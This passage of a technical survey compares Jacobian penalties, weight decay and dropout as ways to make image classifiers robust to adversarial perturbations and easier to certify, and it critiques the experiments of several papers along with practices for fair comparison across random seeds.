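This estimate ranges from 2 to 18 and averages 10. Without the factor of 2, it would average 5. Its standard deviation is about 5.7, more than half the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 inputs with similar Jacobians reduces it to about 0.57. Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for any Jacobian, the variance divided by the square of the true value is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$. For ten classes and a batch of 100, this limits the typical error to about 12% if the inputs' Jacobians have similar norms.

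In their MNIST experiments, one projection per input gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long with the penalty as without it. The largest increase in training time they observed was a factor of about 2, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### Variants of the penalty

Other penalties use the gradient of the loss, the differences between the class gradients, or the curvature of the loss. Hein and Andriushchenko proposed the one based on class-gradient differences, which they called cross-Lipschitz regularisation. Guo and colleagues worked out how these penalties are related in two-class ReLU networks. In the table, $\nu$ is the Euclidean length of the margin's gradient, $q$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The last two columns give each penalty's value for the hand-worked network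 before and after multiplying its output weights by ten.

| Penalty | General formula | With two classes | Original | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ | $\lVert\nabla f_1\rVert_2^2+\lVert\nabla f_2\rVert_2^2$ | 4 | 400 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | $\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{j,k}\lVert\nabla f_j-\nabla f_k\rVert_2^2$ | $\nu^2/2$ | 2 | 200 |
| Loss gradient | $\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2^2$ | $(1-q)^2\nu^2$ | 0.29 | 0.0000008 |
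| Curvature | $\lVert\nabla_x^2\ell\rVert_2$ | $q(1-q)\,\nu^2$ | 0.79 | 0.018 |

Multiplying the scores by ten leaves the robust radius at 0.5 but raises the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties a hundredfold. The loss-gradient penalty almost vanishes because the network has become very confident. A network can therefore, without becoming more robust, reduce its loss-gradient penalty on correctly classified examples by scaling up its scores, or reduce its Jacobian penalty by scaling them down, though the cross-entropy loss counteracts the scaling down.

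The Jacobian penalty also charges for slope that all classes share, which has no effect on the margin. For any number of classes, the cross-Lipschitz penalty equals

$$\frac{2}{C}\left(\lVert J\rVert_F^2 - C\,\lVert\bar g\rVert_2^2\right),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the class gradients. In the hand-worked network, both scores rise with $x_1$, so $\bar g=(1,0)$ and the shared part accounts for half of the squared Jacobian norm. The formula also means that the cross-Lipschitz penalty needs only $C$ gradients. Jakubovitz and Giryes, who treated every pair of classes separately, found it too slow for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

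Training can often remove the shared slope without changing the predictions, because subtracting the same function from every score leaves them the same. Guo and colleagues prove that the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties lead to the same solution in the two-class case when only the last layer is trained. They also fine-tuned networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, using a range of penalty strengths and ten starting points. The two penalties gave similar robustness under four attacks. The curvature penalty did best at reasonably large strengths, but Guo and colleagues did not test it with more than two classes, where it would need further approximations.

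They also give a formula for the length of the smallest change that alters the answer:

$$\frac{1}{q\,\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2q\,(\log 2+\log q)}{1-q}}-1\right).$$

The formula relies on a second-order approximation of the loss that can be very poor, although they describe it as a formal guarantee for ReLU networks. For the original hand-worked network, it gives a distance of 0.51, slightly above the true 0.5. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the estimate to 8.7, although the true distance is still 0.5. Dividing the margin by $\nu$ gives the correct distance in both cases and is exact whenever no ReLU changes state along the way.

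Several newer variants change which part of the Jacobian the penalty targets. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) replaces the sum over all rows with the Euclidean length of the longest row, which is 3 for the Jacobian with rows $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The paper reports higher clean accuracy and better resistance to two gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. *DREG* (2026) returns to penalising the layers separately and weights each unit's contribution by the derivative of its activation function. That derivative is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, so in a ReLU network the method resembles weight decay on the active units.

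*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) controls the appearance of the gradient instead of its size. Robust networks tend to have loss gradients that look like the input image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. The method trains a second network to tell gradients from real images, and trains the classifier to produce gradients that the second network classifies as real images.

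### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes train a network normally and then continue training with the Jacobian penalty. On MNIST, this gave slightly higher clean accuracy (98.44% against 98.35%) and slightly more robustness than using the penalty from the start. Because the penalty is added after normal training, it can also improve an existing network. They penalise the Jacobian's norm rather than its square, so their penalty strengths are not comparable with those of Hoffman and colleagues.

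They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the class changes. The table gives the average length of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's Euclidean length.

| Training | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST DeepFool distance | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
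| No defence | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.0% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy. The comparison with adversarial training is less informative, because the version tested barely changed the distance on CIFAR-10 and was probably weak. The Jacobian penalty's advantage over the cross-Lipschitz penalty is also uncertain, since Guo and colleagues found little difference between the two across many penalty strengths. On MNIST, the loss-gradient penalty did better than the Jacobian penalty against an attack that makes large changes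 to a few pixels.

A stronger penalty did not always make the network more robust. On MNIST, raising the penalty strength to ten times its best value reduced clean accuracy from 98.4% to 95.2% and the DeepFool distance from 34.2% to 33.5%. The margins may have shrunk faster than the slopes, but Jakubovitz and Giryes did not report margins.

They also tried penalising the derivatives of an earlier layer's output instead of the class scores. The MNIST distance fell to 28.2% when they used the layer one before the scores and to 23.2% when they used the layer two before. They suggest that the later layers, which the penalty no longer restricts, can compensate by becoming steeper.

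All these distances come from successful attacks, so they are upper bounds on the robust radii. A smaller adversarial perturbation could exist for any of the images.

### Slopes away from the training points

A network can have a zero Jacobian at a training input and still change its answer a short distance away. Suppose that a network has one input value, the correct class always scores 1, and its rival scores

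$$50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01).$$

At the training input $x=0$, the margin is 1, the rival's ReLU is off and the Jacobian is zero. The slope jumps to 50 at $x=0.01$, and the classes tie at $x=0.03$. Dividing the margin by the slope at $x=0$ would wrongly suggest unlimited robustness.

The penalty does not reduce the weight of 50, because that weight has no effect on the Jacobian at $x=0$. Another training input between 0.01 and 0.03 would make the penalty apply to the weight. Weight decay would shrink it regardless of where the training inputs are.

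The penalty's gradient also contains no direct information about where the ReLUs switch. Hoffman and colleagues derive this gradient for fully connected networks, and every term in the gradient for the biases contains the second derivative of the activation function. For a ReLU this derivative is zero away from the bend, so the penalty can shrink weights on active paths but cannot directly move a bend farther from a training input by changing a bias. This matters for certificates too, because stable units make verification easier. Hoffman and colleagues' MNIST network uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that does not have this problem.

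In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the Jacobian stays accurate for image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They changed each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in 2,048 random directions and recorded the smallest change at which the encoder's response differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10% in size or direction.

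For the seven trained encoders, the median was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels (root mean square over the pixels), where one grey level is 1/255 of the pixel range. For the three encoders trained on labelled images, it was between 0.12 and 0.16. A largest-change radius of 2/255 allows a change of two grey levels at every pixel, which is more than 12 times the median for any of these three. In most cases the Jacobian stopped being accurate before the change reached the size of the rounding error in an ordinary 8-bit image.

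In random directions, the response was larger than the Jacobian predicted over short distances and smaller over longer ones. In the steepest direction, it was smaller than predicted from the start. These encoders were not trained with a Jacobian penalty, which might well keep the Jacobian accurate over longer distances. Still, the measurements show that its accuracy at the usual radii needs checking.

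Jakubovitz and Giryes provide some evidence from a penalised network. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.0315 at the original images and from 0.188 to 0.055 at the images altered by DeepFool. With the penalty, the norm was therefore 75% higher at the altered images than at the originals, compared with 34% higher without it. The altered images were not equally far from the originals in the two cases, because DeepFool had to move farther to fool the penalised network.

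Applying the penalty at altered inputs as well would not give a bound for the whole region, because it would add only a finite set of points. Jakubovitz and Giryes tried this, and also tried points where the Jacobian norm was largest, but penalising the original inputs worked best. They do not establish why.

### A bound on the loss under attack

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to the worst loss that an attacker can cause. Let $x^*$ be the worst input within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. A first-order expansion gives

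$$\ell(x^*) \approx \ell(x)+\nabla_x\ell(x)\cdot(x^*-x) \;\le\; \ell(x)+\sqrt2\,\epsilon\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F \;\le\; \ell(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\epsilon\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 .$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ is the highest rate at which cross-entropy can change with the scores. For the largest-change norm, the corresponding penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian. Minimising the ordinary loss plus a Jacobian penalty therefore minimises an upper bound on the approximate worst loss.

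The inequalities are proved, but the approximation at the start has no error bound. The one-input network with the hidden slope of 50 shows how badly it can fail. At $x=0$ with $\epsilon=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.34, but the true worst loss is 1.31 because the rival class's score is 2 at $x=0.05$. The result would be a guarantee if the scores were linear throughout the region, or if it included a bound on the approximation error.

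Wu and Li also prove a bound on how much higher the penalised loss can be on new examples than on the training set. It assumes that weights and inputs are bounded and that no ReLU input is exactly zero. The bound grows with the square root of the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. In their experiment, with over 100,000 weights and 1,000 training images, a single term of the bound exceeds 10,000 for the largest-change version. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so the bound is too loose to be useful. It also does not bound the true worst loss.

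The experiments are more encouraging. Wu and Li trained a five-layer ReLU network and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5:

| Penalty strength | Squared Jacobian norm | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 89.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6% | 87.6% |

Both accuracies improved, perhaps because ordinary training overfits on only 1,000 images. The large fall in the Jacobian norm came with a gain of 17.5 points in accuracy under attack, but cutting the norm by a further 70% added less than one point. Their inequality applies at this radius only if the penalty strength is at least 0.5, and neither penalty was that strong. In the training run they plotted, the penalised loss stayed above the loss under attack, but this does not confirm the inequality, because an attack finds only a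 lower limit on the worst loss.

### When small gradients mislead an attack

Many attacks use the gradient of the loss to change the input. If the gradient is zero or very small, the attack can fail even though an adversarial example is close by. In the one-input network, the gradient is zero at $x=0$, so an attack that starts there never reaches the change of class at 0.03. A random starting point helps only if it falls beyond 0.01. With a radius of 0.04, that happens in about three of eight attempts.

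High confidence can have the same effect even when the slope of the scores is large. The loss gradient contains the factor $1-q$, which is about $10^{-9}$ at a margin of 20. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient can still work when it is small, but if it becomes small enough, rounding distorts it or makes it zero. Hoffman and colleagues saw this with defensive distillation, a defence that divides the network's scores by a constant (100 in their case) during training. The network seemed robust when they attacked it without the division, but the same attacks succeeded when they restored the division, which brought the gradients back to a usable size.

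In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a standard ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. After ten steps of projected gradient descent, the network still classified 0.25% of them correctly. The loss gradient on those images was about 100,000 times smaller than on the rest. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero, so the small gradients had only hidden the network's weakness.

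The difference is often much larger for networks trained to resist attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, re-tested published defences. In all but one case it found lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 of 49 cases and 30 points in eight.

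This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Chan and colleagues, who trained a network's gradients to look like images. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3, their network kept 98.1% accuracy under 40 steps of projected gradient descent, 0.7 points below its clean accuracy, while an ordinary network fell to 0%. The gain may be real, but the method directly reshapes the gradients that the attack follows. An attack that uses no gradients, or a verifier, would be a better test.

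Robustness tests of any network trained with a Jacobian penalty should at least use several random starting points and an attack on the score differences instead of the loss. Hoffman and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the scores, generally found smaller adversarial changes than projected gradient descent. They suspect that the penalty made projected gradient descent less reliable in some of their CIFAR-10 tests.

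### Penalties at ImageNet scale

Hoffman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with their penalty and found better resistance to attacks but no visible improvement under random noise. They ran each setting once and call the results preliminary. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) penalises the gradient of the loss. It avoids differentiating twice by using finite differences, which estimate the gradient's size from the change in the loss over a short step. Training an ImageNet network this way took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

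Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much stronger results with a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier. They penalised the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which is the appropriate measure when perturbations are limited by their largest change to any input value. Both the penalised and the adversarially trained network started from a pretrained network. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three radii.

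| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty came within 4.5 points of adversarial training at the largest radius and took 63% as long per batch, without using any attacked images. It lowered clean accuracy by more than six points. AutoAttack is a demanding test, so small gradients alone probably don't explain the result. The penalty evidently affected the network's behaviour well beyond the training points, although its formula does not guarantee this.

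The penalty's effect depends heavily on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with smooth functions of similar shape, and the penalty then gave nearly the same clean and attacked accuracy as adversarial training. With ReLUs, clean accuracy fell sharply and attacked accuracy barely rose. This is probably because a smooth unit's slope changes gradually with its input, so the penalty can adjust where the unit becomes steep. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 instead, which gives the penalty no gradual change to work with.

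This complicates certification, because the networks that benefit most from the penalty are smooth, while most verification methods were designed for ReLU networks. Linear relaxation can also enclose smooth functions between straight lines, but splitting a unit into an on case and an off case no longer makes it linear. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not try to certify their networks.

### Penalising a bound that holds everywhere

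The blind spot disappears if the penalty acts on an upper bound for the slope over all inputs. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output. They compute a number $\rho$ such that the Euclidean slope is at most $\sqrt\rho$ everywhere, and minimise

$$\frac12\,(\text{sum of squared errors})+\beta\rho .$$

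Finding the smallest valid $\rho$ for fixed weights is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. Optimizing the weights at the same time makes the problem non-convex, so Yin and Lesage-Landry start from a trained network and alternate between two steps. One step tightens the bound for the current weights. The other improves the hidden weights without changing the output weights, the bound's auxiliary variables or the pattern of active ReLUs on the training data. Each step is a convex problem that allows the current network as a solution, so the objective never gets worse. The final network may still be far from optimal, because the fixed activation patterns may be poor.

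Yin and Lesage-Landry tested the method on regression problems, using networks with 100 hidden units, on clean data and under projected gradient descent attacks with radii of 0.1 and 0.2. On several datasets, the resulting networks had lower median errors than the alternatives both with and without attacks, though this also depended on the starting network. If the output were the margin of a two-class classifier, dividing it by $\sqrt\rho$ would give a certified Euclidean radius at any input. They have not tested classification, however, and their convex step applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

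## What happens when the three are compared on the same task

In direct comparisons, a Jacobian penalty lowers the slope at the data far more than weight decay or dropout does. The results for attacks are less complete. The most detailed comparison with certificates covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the best regulariser there depended on the dataset. Two training runs of the same method can also differ more than runs of two different methods, so each result depends heavily on how the experiment was designed.

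### Slopes at the test images

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with each regulariser alone and with all three together, then did the same with a larger network on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over five runs. The norm is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on the test set.

| Regulariser | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
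|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The Jacobian penalty cut the norm by a factor of about 30 on both datasets. Weight decay cut it by a factor of seven on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Dropout lowered it by a third on MNIST but raised it by 60% on CIFAR-10, where it also gave the best clean accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues write that the order of the methods stayed more or less the same on both datasets, but dropout went from better than no regularisation on MNIST to worse on CIFAR-10.

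Without the margins, we can't tell from these slopes whether the dropout network on CIFAR-10 was less robust than the unregularised one.

On CIFAR-10, combining the regularisers gave slightly higher clean accuracy than weight decay alone and less than a fifth of the Jacobian norm. Compared with the Jacobian penalty alone, the combination had 3.2 points higher clean accuracy and a modestly larger norm. The combination was also the most accurate with only 30 training images per class, reaching 33.4% on CIFAR-10 against 26.6% with no regulariser.

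The tuning favoured the Jacobian penalty. Hoffman and colleagues tuned its strength on MNIST for clean accuracy and resistance to random noise, but took the weight decay and dropout settings from reference implementations. They reused all the MNIST values on CIFAR-10. Their weight decay of 0.0005 was fairly weak. Abuduweili and Liu needed 0.01, twenty times as much, to cut the Lipschitz constant of their MNIST network by more than half. With proper tuning, weight decay might have come closer to the Jacobian penalty's results, but it probably would not have matched them.

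### Slopes elsewhere

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at several dropout rates and, in separate runs, at several strengths of weight decay. For each network they recorded the steepest slope in any direction at any training image. This slope fell as dropout increased and, with some noise, as weight decay increased.

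The contradiction with Hoffman and colleagues' result may come from where dropout was applied. Khromov and Singh placed it before every block of convolutional layers and before the last layer, while Hoffman and colleagues used it only in the fully connected layers near the output. The two studies also used different networks and slope measures, so this explanation is untested. In Yang and colleagues' ordinary training runs, dropout changed the slope by at most a tenth. Dropout does not reliably make a network smoother.

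The maximum slope over training images is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Khromov and Singh checked how far off it was on a task with two input values, where they could sample the whole input region densely. The steepest slope at a training point was 135.8 and the steepest they found anywhere was 144.2, while the product of the layer norms was 389.1. For an ImageNet network, they mixed pairs or groups of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes, and the slopes at these mixtures were less than twice as large. The measure therefore seems adequate for comparing the smoothness of networks around the data, although a certificate still needs an upper bound.

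Jordan and Dimakis computed the slope (the local Lipschitz constant) exactly, which restricted them to a toy task. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 256 labelled points in a square, and computed the slope over the whole square every 25 epochs. They compared no regularisation with an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights), an L2 penalty and adversarial training. They used a search to set the two weight penalties at strengths that did not affect training accuracy.

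The Lipschitz constant rose during training under every method. It stayed lowest with adversarial training and was higher with the L2 penalty than with no regularisation. Small weights limit only an upper bound on the slope, so the slope itself can still increase. Adam may have contributed because it applies an L2 penalty unevenly, but Jordan and Dimakis did not test this.

One toy dataset can show that weight decay does not always lower the Lipschitz constant, but it cannot establish how often this happens. The constant over the whole square also depends on the steepest part of the decision boundary, which may be far from most of the data points. The methods described do not include dropout or a Jacobian penalty, so none of the experiments covered here ranks all three regularisers by their exact Lipschitz constants.

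### Noise, unfamiliar digits and attacks

Hoffman and colleagues compared the regularisers one at a time under random noise, and on MNIST the Jacobian penalty preserved the most accuracy. But noise resistance was one of their two criteria for choosing the penalty's strength, and they had not tuned the other regularisers for it. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack, because in hundreds of dimensions very little of it points towards the nearest decision boundary.

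In plots of these networks' decision regions on random planes through a test image, weight decay gave smoother boundaries without necessarily enlarging the regions, while the Jacobian penalty pushed the boundaries outwards. A random plane usually misses the closest point on the boundary, so the plots can overstate its distance from the image.

The smoothest network was not the most accurate on data from a different source. Hoffman and colleagues tested the MNIST networks on 2,007 handwritten digits from another dataset, USPS. Accuracy was 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9% with dropout, 83.3% with weight decay and 85.7% with all three. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±1 point, so only weight decay and the combination clearly improved on no regularisation.

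The attack tests in the same paper do not compare the three regularisers, because all the base models already included weight decay and all except the ResNet-18 models included dropout. Hoffman and colleagues then added the Jacobian penalty, adversarial training or both. The penalty made the MNIST network, which already had both standard regularisers, more resistant to projected gradient descent and to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The tests do not show how the penalty would perform in place of weight decay and dropout, or whether weight decay protects better than dropout.

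On MNIST the Jacobian penalty also beat adversarial training, but the adversarial training was weak. Its attack took a single step and changed each pixel by at most 0.01, whereas the test attack, projected gradient descent, could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. Hoffman and colleagues did not run a verifier on any of these networks, so they reported no certified accuracy.

Hein and Andriushchenko provide a cleaner attack comparison. They trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, dropout or their cross-Lipschitz penalty, a close relative of the Jacobian penalty, and tuned each method separately. The attack needed input changes two to three times as large in Euclidean norm to succeed against the cross-Lipschitz networks, both with and without data augmentation. These networks were slightly less accurate on clean inputs, and computing the penalty made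 training ten times slower.

The attack approximates the network by a linear function at the image, finds the smallest change that would alter that function's predicted class, and scales the change until the network's own prediction changes. It is much simpler than the attacks in AutoAttack, so it may overestimate the distances. The error could also differ between methods, because the cross-Lipschitz penalty reshapes the gradients the attack uses. A factor of two to three is a large effect, but it would be more convincing if a stronger attack or a certificate confirmed it.

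### Certificates for networks with one hidden layer

For smaller networks, Hein and Andriushchenko computed lower and upper bounds on the true robustness radius of each test image. Their margin-and-slope theorem gave the lower bound, a certified Euclidean radius, and the attack gave the upper bound. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units with a smooth approximation to the ReLU.

They gave every method two learning rates and four regularisation strengths, so each had eight chances to do well. They also repeated the comparison with data augmentation and with adversarial training, in which attacked images replaced half of each batch. The outcome depended on the dataset:

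| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack distances | Certified radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-Lipschitz similar or better | Cross-Lipschitz longer | Cross-Lipschitz longer |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-Lipschitz good with augmentation | Cross-Lipschitz good with augmentation | No clear advantage for cross-Lipschitz |
| German traffic signs | Dropout clearly best | Dropout and cross-Lipschitz similar, both good | Weight decay and cross-Lipschitz slightly longer than dropout |

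The MNIST result is the strongest evidence that a penalty on input gradients can improve certificates as well as resistance to attacks. For one image of the digit 1, the attack needed a change of length 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The image that fooled the cross-Lipschitz network looked like something between a 1 and an 8, while the other two still clearly looked like a 1.

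Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that the simple network's poor overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 hid any benefit. Dropout did well on robustness only on the traffic sign data, which have 43 classes. There, the dropout networks resisted the attack about as well as the cross-Lipschitz ones, but their certificates covered slightly shorter distances. The attack may have overestimated their robustness, or the certificates may have underestimated it, since the slope bound treats each pair of hidden units separately and may be looser for some networks than for others.

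The choice of certificate can change the ranking. Hein and Andriushchenko also computed certificates from a global slope bound, which is faster because it needs only one calculation per network. The table gives the average global certificate as a fraction of the local one, for networks trained without augmentation or attacked images.

| Regulariser | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
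| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

On MNIST, the globally certified radius averaged about two-thirds of the local one with weight decay, but only a fifth with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. If these averages are typical, a cross-Lipschitz network would need a local radius more than three times as large as a weight-decay network's to match its global radius. This gap is consistent with the cross-Lipschitz penalty acting only at the training images. A product of layer norms would not reflect most of the penalty's benefit.

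### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified accuracy depends on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. They trained ten small residual networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.0001 for all the networks and stopped training when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images.

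They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The radii are in the ℓ∞ norm, and the standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
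| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The clean accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.007 varied about 500 times as much, and the best and worst seeds were up to 83 points apart. Networks trained with the same method can therefore have nearly the same clean accuracy but very different certified accuracy.

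Part of this spread comes from measuring at a single radius. The mean share certified on MNIST falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in the radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001, or about 14% of the radius. Moderate differences between seeds in the typical certified radius therefore become large differences in the share certified at 0.007. At the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, all of these networks would probably have little or no certified accuracy.

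The stopping rule may have added to the spread, because slopes tend to rise during training and some runs presumably needed more epochs than others to reach the accuracy threshold. In one of Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, the steepest slope at a training point grew 63-fold from the start of training to the end.

Le and Cao compare the spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. They are right to warn about the missing confidence intervals, but their comparison doesn't show that the gains were due to chance. Their standard deviations come from ordinary training and from radii at which certified accuracy was changing quickly. Results may vary much less for methods designed for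 certification, tested at other radii and on more images.

They also tested whether the seeds that gave the most certifiable networks on some images did so on others. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' results on one half with those on the other. On MNIST the correlation was above 0.96, so some networks were consistently easier to certify than others. On the Mars images it was much weaker, with a minimum that the paper gives as 0.31 in one place and 0.455 in another. With only 50 images in each half, chance can change a network's certified share by about seven percentage points, as much as changing the seed did for most of the radii tested on the Mars images.

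Le and Cao advise against choosing the best seed, because this amounts to tuning on the test set. Their objection applies to anyone comparing training methods. Someone who needs a single certified network can reasonably train several, choose one using validation images, and report its certified accuracy on separate test images. Choosing the seed using the test images would make the reported accuracy too high.

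### How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison changes only the regulariser and keeps everything else that affects the slope or the proof the same, including architecture, input scaling, optimiser and training length. Among Khromov and Singh's convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the steepest slope at a training image was 756 at a width setting of 10 and 106 at a setting of 40. This sevenfold difference is larger than the effect of weight decay in Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Switching from SGD to Adam also greatly raised the slope in a small fully connected network.

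A regulariser can slow training, so after the same number of steps the regularised network may be smoother only because it is less fully trained. One solution is to train every network until its training loss stops improving, and to report clean accuracy and training loss with the certificates. Le and Cao instead stopped training at a fixed test accuracy, which makes the networks equally accurate but uses the test images during training.

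Every method, including the unregularised baseline, should get the same number of tuning runs. Hein and Andriushchenko did this well for their residual networks, where the baseline had no penalty strength to tune but could use six to eight learning rates. An equal number of runs is not enough if one method's search range is too narrow, so the range should be extended when the best setting is at its edge. The criterion for choosing the best setting must also be the same for all methods, for example the highest certified accuracy on validation images among networks that lose no more than one point of clean accuracy.

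Comparing networks with similar clean accuracy matters because certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the dropout network was 5.3 points more accurate than the one with the Jacobian penalty, so comparing their certified accuracies would mix this difference with the difference in robustness. A plot of certified against clean accuracy for all the runs shows whether the ranking depends on the clean accuracy at which the networks are compared.

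A comparison of the three methods should use the same verifier, settings, hardware and time limit, and the same test images, norm and radii. Le and Cao chose a limit of five minutes because α,β-CROWN had solved the vast majority of its competition problems within that time. A time limit is hard to interpret without knowing the hardware, since a faster processor completes more of the search in five minutes.

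The results should separate proofs, counterexamples and unfinished searches. Suppose that two networks give these results on the same 100 images, with misclassified images counted as counterexamples:

| Network | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Network A has the higher certified accuracy, but B may well be more robust, because A's true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70% and B's is between 50% and 85%. The only safe conclusion is that this verifier can prove more about A. A longer time limit or a second verifier could settle the question by reducing the number of undecided images.

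Several seeds are needed for each method, and the number depends on the spread. If both methods have a standard deviation of $s$ points and $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} .$$

With ten runs per method and the MNIST standard deviation of 28.9 points, the difference between two methods' means has a standard error of 12.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 27 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points at the 5% significance level, each method needs about $16\,s^2/d^2$ runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. Detecting a 10-point difference therefore takes about 130 runs per method with the MNIST standard deviation, but only about six with the standard deviation of 6 points seen at most of the Mars radii.

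Comparing radii instead of percentages can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Each network can be certified at several radii to find the one at which half of the images are still certified. By the rough estimate above, this radius varied by only about 14% between seeds on MNIST. A regulariser that doubled it would be obvious after a few runs, while one that raised it by 5% would need more than a hundred. Seed variation is therefore a serious problem when measuring small improvements, but not effects as large as the one Hein and Andriushchenko found in their attack distances.

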